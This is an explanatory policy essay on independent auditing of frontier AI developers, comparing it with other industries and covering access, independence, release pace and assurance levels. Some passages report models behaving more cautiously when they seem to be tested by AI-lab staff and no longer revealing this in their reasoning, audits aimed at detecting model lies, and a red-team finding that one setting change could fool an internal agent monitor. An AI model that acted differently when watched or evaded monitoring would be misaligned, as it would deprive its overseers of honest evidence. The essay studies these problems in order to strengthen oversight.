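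Researchers disagree about how closely AI policy should follow older industries. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes one group that would apply the controls of safety-critical industries to AI almost unchanged. Others have tried hazard-analysis tools from aviation and medical devices on machine-learning systems. These tools uncovered problems but needed continuous monitoring after release to remain workable. Kierans and colleagues themselves would borrow a different tool for each type of harm. That seems sensible for scrutiny too, because checking a product for bias has little in common with checking whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

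### Harm that outsiders can measure

The audits of face-analysis software showed that some harms from AI are nearly as easy to measure as a factory's discharge. Many others come to light through incident reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) compared 300 recent entries in the AI Incident Database with four types of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, security failures and social harms such as emotional dependence. These covered every entry except minor harms and incidents involving specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

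The catastrophes the state laws target are harder to measure because none has happened. Suppose one developer runs a 1% risk of catastrophe each year and another runs a 0.1% risk. The first has a 95% chance of getting through five years without one, and the second a 99.5% chance, so their records will probably look identical. Safety engineers in other industries address this by studying near misses. AI has had near misses too, but California did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) explains that SB 53's reporting duty centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

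Auditors who cannot count harms need an agreed test, but AI has many possible tests and no agreement on which to use. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of methods for auditing whole AI systems, found more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. About two thirds of the audits were only concepts or proposals, and over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard for evaluators, but it mainly covers matters such as their access, independence and freedom to publish, and there is still no agreement on how much risk is acceptable.

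Outsiders can sometimes get companies to improve without a standard to hold them to. Pulp mills fixed smells that their permits didn't cover, because residents could judge the result themselves. By the same logic, outsiders can probably push AI developers to go beyond the law on faults that users notice, but will find it much harder on the risks that the laws were written to address.

### What repeated testing can and cannot find

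Testers can put the same question to an AI model thousands of times, which makes software easier to inspect in one respect than a factory, where a past pollution discharge cannot be rerun. If the model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, about 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Goyal and colleagues tested how far extra data and computing power can replace access to a model's internals. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied each auditor's size, how many queries it could make, and how much of the model it could see.

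- **Fairness:** The auditors estimated how differently 1,650 small classifiers treated two groups. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the internals.
- **Manipulation:** The auditors tried to catch a developer that answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the internals was decisive.
- **Lies:** The auditors looked for lies told by four large language models. Seeing a single internal layer made most of the difference.

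The first two tests used models far simpler than a frontier model, and better auditing methods might do more with the same access. Still, the results suggest that a legal right would add most when a company is trying to fool outsiders, because they may need to see inside the model to catch it. Persistent outsiders can find unfair treatment without special access.

Repeated testing also fails if the model recognises who is testing it. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the non-profit lab Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who seemed to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models were more cautious with people who appeared to work at AI labs. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer ones no longer do, so the behaviour is harder to detect. Maurice Chiodo,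 a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants to sample models' behaviour when they don't think they are being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples would not reveal new problems before they happen.

The public cannot test unreleased models, although developers use them to write code, run experiments and train other models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes what access from inside a developer can add. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that changing one setting caused the system to misclassify an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely. It called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure.

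### Secrecy and the shortage of evaluators

Public disclosure can achieve less in AI than it did in other industries, because a developer that publishes how its monitoring works may help someone evade it, a risk a mill doesn't face when it publishes its discharge figures. On-site work reduces this problem because evaluators can use the company's computers and leave the sensitive data there. Charnock and colleagues compare this with European Central Bank inspections, where inspectors work in lockable rooms and have read-only access to the bank's systems.

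Auditors who work alongside employees can also lose their independence. The law professor Lilian Edwards told Krywko that embedding auditors among employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Ayres and Braithwaite had the same worry about regulators, and their remedy of adding rival watchdogs requires enough qualified people.

AI does not yet have a sufficient supply of qualified, independent auditors. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Many experts also own shares in AI companies. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members own shares if they disclose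 them.

The small number of developers also makes it harder for auditors to stay independent. In other fields, a common rule treats a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. A firm that audited only the six companies in the White House accord, for equal fees, would get 16.7% from each. A large accounting firm could stay under the limit but would need outside technical experts. Brundage and colleagues suggest accrediting auditors and training academic researchers to do some of the work.

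### Whose opinion a developer needs

People who live near a pulp mill can put pressure on it at permit hearings, but those harmed by an AI developer's products could be anywhere, have no such hearing to attend, and may never learn which model was involved. Business customers have more influence. Brundage and colleagues expect them to favour audited models, as insurers might, but acknowledge that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence, give little priority to selling to businesses or releasing products at all. Customers also have more reason to ask whether a model works reliably than whether a stranger could misuse it.

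Accidents can hurt the developer directly. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Such losses give it a selfish reason to want better controls, whatever outsiders think.

Employees of AI developers may be the closest equivalent to a mill's neighbours. They see the work, more than a thousand of them signed the July statement on slowing AI, and they can bring safer habits to a competitor if they move there. But employees' concerns did not prevent four leading developers from weakening their pledges to pause.

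### Few companies, and a penalty for going first

Six AI chief executives should be easier to persuade than the many manufacturers of connected devices, which were slow to adopt disclosure policies. Sam Altman's same-day pledge to copy Anthropic's embedded evaluators shows how fast a promise can spread in AI, though the practice has spread more slowly.

Negligence law could help good practice spread. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found the operator at fault, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. If one AI developer shows that a precaution is affordable, a court might ask why its competitors did not take it.

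The law can also penalise a company that volunteers for scrutiny. After a data breach at Capital One, a court ordered the bank to hand over a report by its security consultant. Charnock and colleagues warn that voluntary assessments could expose well-intentioned developers to legal and reputational risks while shielding those that refuse. Audits also take staff time, and a company that delays a model to fix what an auditor found may lose customers to a competitor that had no audit.

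Nuclear utilities faced little of the competition that AI developers face, so their success with voluntary safety practices is a poor guide to AI. When a law requires every AI developer to take the same precautions, none is put at a disadvantage by taking them first, but a developer that does more than the law requires still is.

### An annual audit of a monthly product

Suppose an auditor reviews 12 months of a developer's work and takes three more months to finish. The developer publishes the report a month later, about the longest delay Illinois allows. The newest information in the report is four months old at publication, and 16 months old by the time the next report comes out a year later.

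This delay matters less for a paper mill, which will probably have the same treatment plant next year, than for an AI developer. Anthropic launched 12 models between January and early December 2026, not counting restricted models, according to the *Release notes* (2026) for its apps and the *Release notes* (2026) for its developer platform. From Opus 4.6 on 5 February to Fable 5.2 on 9 November, the average gap between launches was 25 days.

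On this schedule, an audit of calendar year 2025 would have come out at the end of April 2026. The newest model it covered would have been Opus 4.5, but Anthropic had already launched three newer models by then. By early December, it had launched 12 newer models, and the next report was still almost five months away. If the audit had also covered the company's voluntary safety policy, the April report would have described a promise to pause that Anthropic had dropped in February.

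The number of launches is a somewhat inflated measure of how much changed. Some of the 12 were smaller, cheaper models, and a finding about who can stop a release may stay true through many launches. But safety can also change without a launch. On 7 October, for example, Anthropic stopped one of its agent services from opening web addresses that had not already appeared in the session, to reduce the risk of data theft.

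Disclosure duties suit the pace of AI development better than annual audits do, because the state laws require a transparency report with each new frontier model. The public therefore gets the company's own account long before the audited one.

Fast releases could help or hurt as norms form. A developer that launches a model almost every month could make a precaution routine within a year, whereas a mill may make major investments only once a decade. But each launch is also a chance to drop the precaution, and Anthropic's promise to pause lasted less than two and a half years.

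### Assurance levels and continuous audits

Brundage and colleagues propose that private auditors, under public supervision, examine whole companies and not just models. An auditor who checks only the best-known product might miss a riskier internal one. Brundage and colleagues also define four assurance levels, from which readers can judge how much an audit could have missed.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | Expected readiness, as of January 2026 |
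|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, plus some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | Already possible |
| 2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Parts of the models' internals, test records, decision records and staff | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
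| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any model, process or decision, with automated monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything in level 3, plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed that heavy investment would begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first level 1 audits. A higher level means more confidence in the auditor's conclusion. It doesn't imply that the company is safer, since an auditor could be very sure that a company's safeguards are poor.

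Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle to level 1. Auditing each of Anthropic's 12 models would have cost $3.6 million to $7.2 million, much less than Anthropic expects to invest in its programme with Accenture. Time and people are scarcer than money. An audit lasting a few weeks takes about as long as the average gap between launches, and Anthropic launched three models in September.

To keep audits current, Brundage and colleagues propose matching the timing of each check to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and examine training runs, releases and incidents as they happen. Software would continuously monitor the settings that change fastest. If the company made a material change, its certificate would be flagged or downgraded until auditors had reviewed the change.

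Nobody has agreed on what counts as a material change. If Anthropic's certificate had been suspended for a three-week review at every launch, it would have been invalid for 207 of the 298 days from 5 February to 30 November. A rule that required fewer suspensions would keep it valid for longer but could let a dangerous change go unreviewed.

Charnock and colleagues also recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. If each report took a month to publish, its newest information would be at most four months old when the next report appeared. At Anthropic's 2026 pace, readers would by then be about five launches behind, compared with about 19 under the annual schedule.

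Any such auditing system could turn into box-ticking, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. Companies learn to satisfy whatever auditors measure, and standards bodies often take years to update rules while AI changes within months. If auditors get more freedom to choose their methods, companies can look for a lenient auditor. Brundage and colleagues want an independent body, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies, to inspect AI auditors and withdraw their credentials if necessary. Congress created that board after the Enron accounting scandal, but conflicts of interest in financial auditing have persisted.

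The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's narrowly drawn hiring-audit law as an example. Several people behind the frontier-auditing proposal also work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and would gain from more auditing. However, they oppose giving companies broad protection from lawsuits in return for a shallow audit, an arrangement that would suit both auditors and developers.

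Under the proposal, auditors would compare companies with industry best practice as well as with the law and their own policies. This could help voluntary precautions spread, because one developer's extra effort would become a standard for the others. But that standard could also fall. After the retreat from pledges to pause, an auditor who relied on current industry practice might not criticise a developer that had never made such a pledge.
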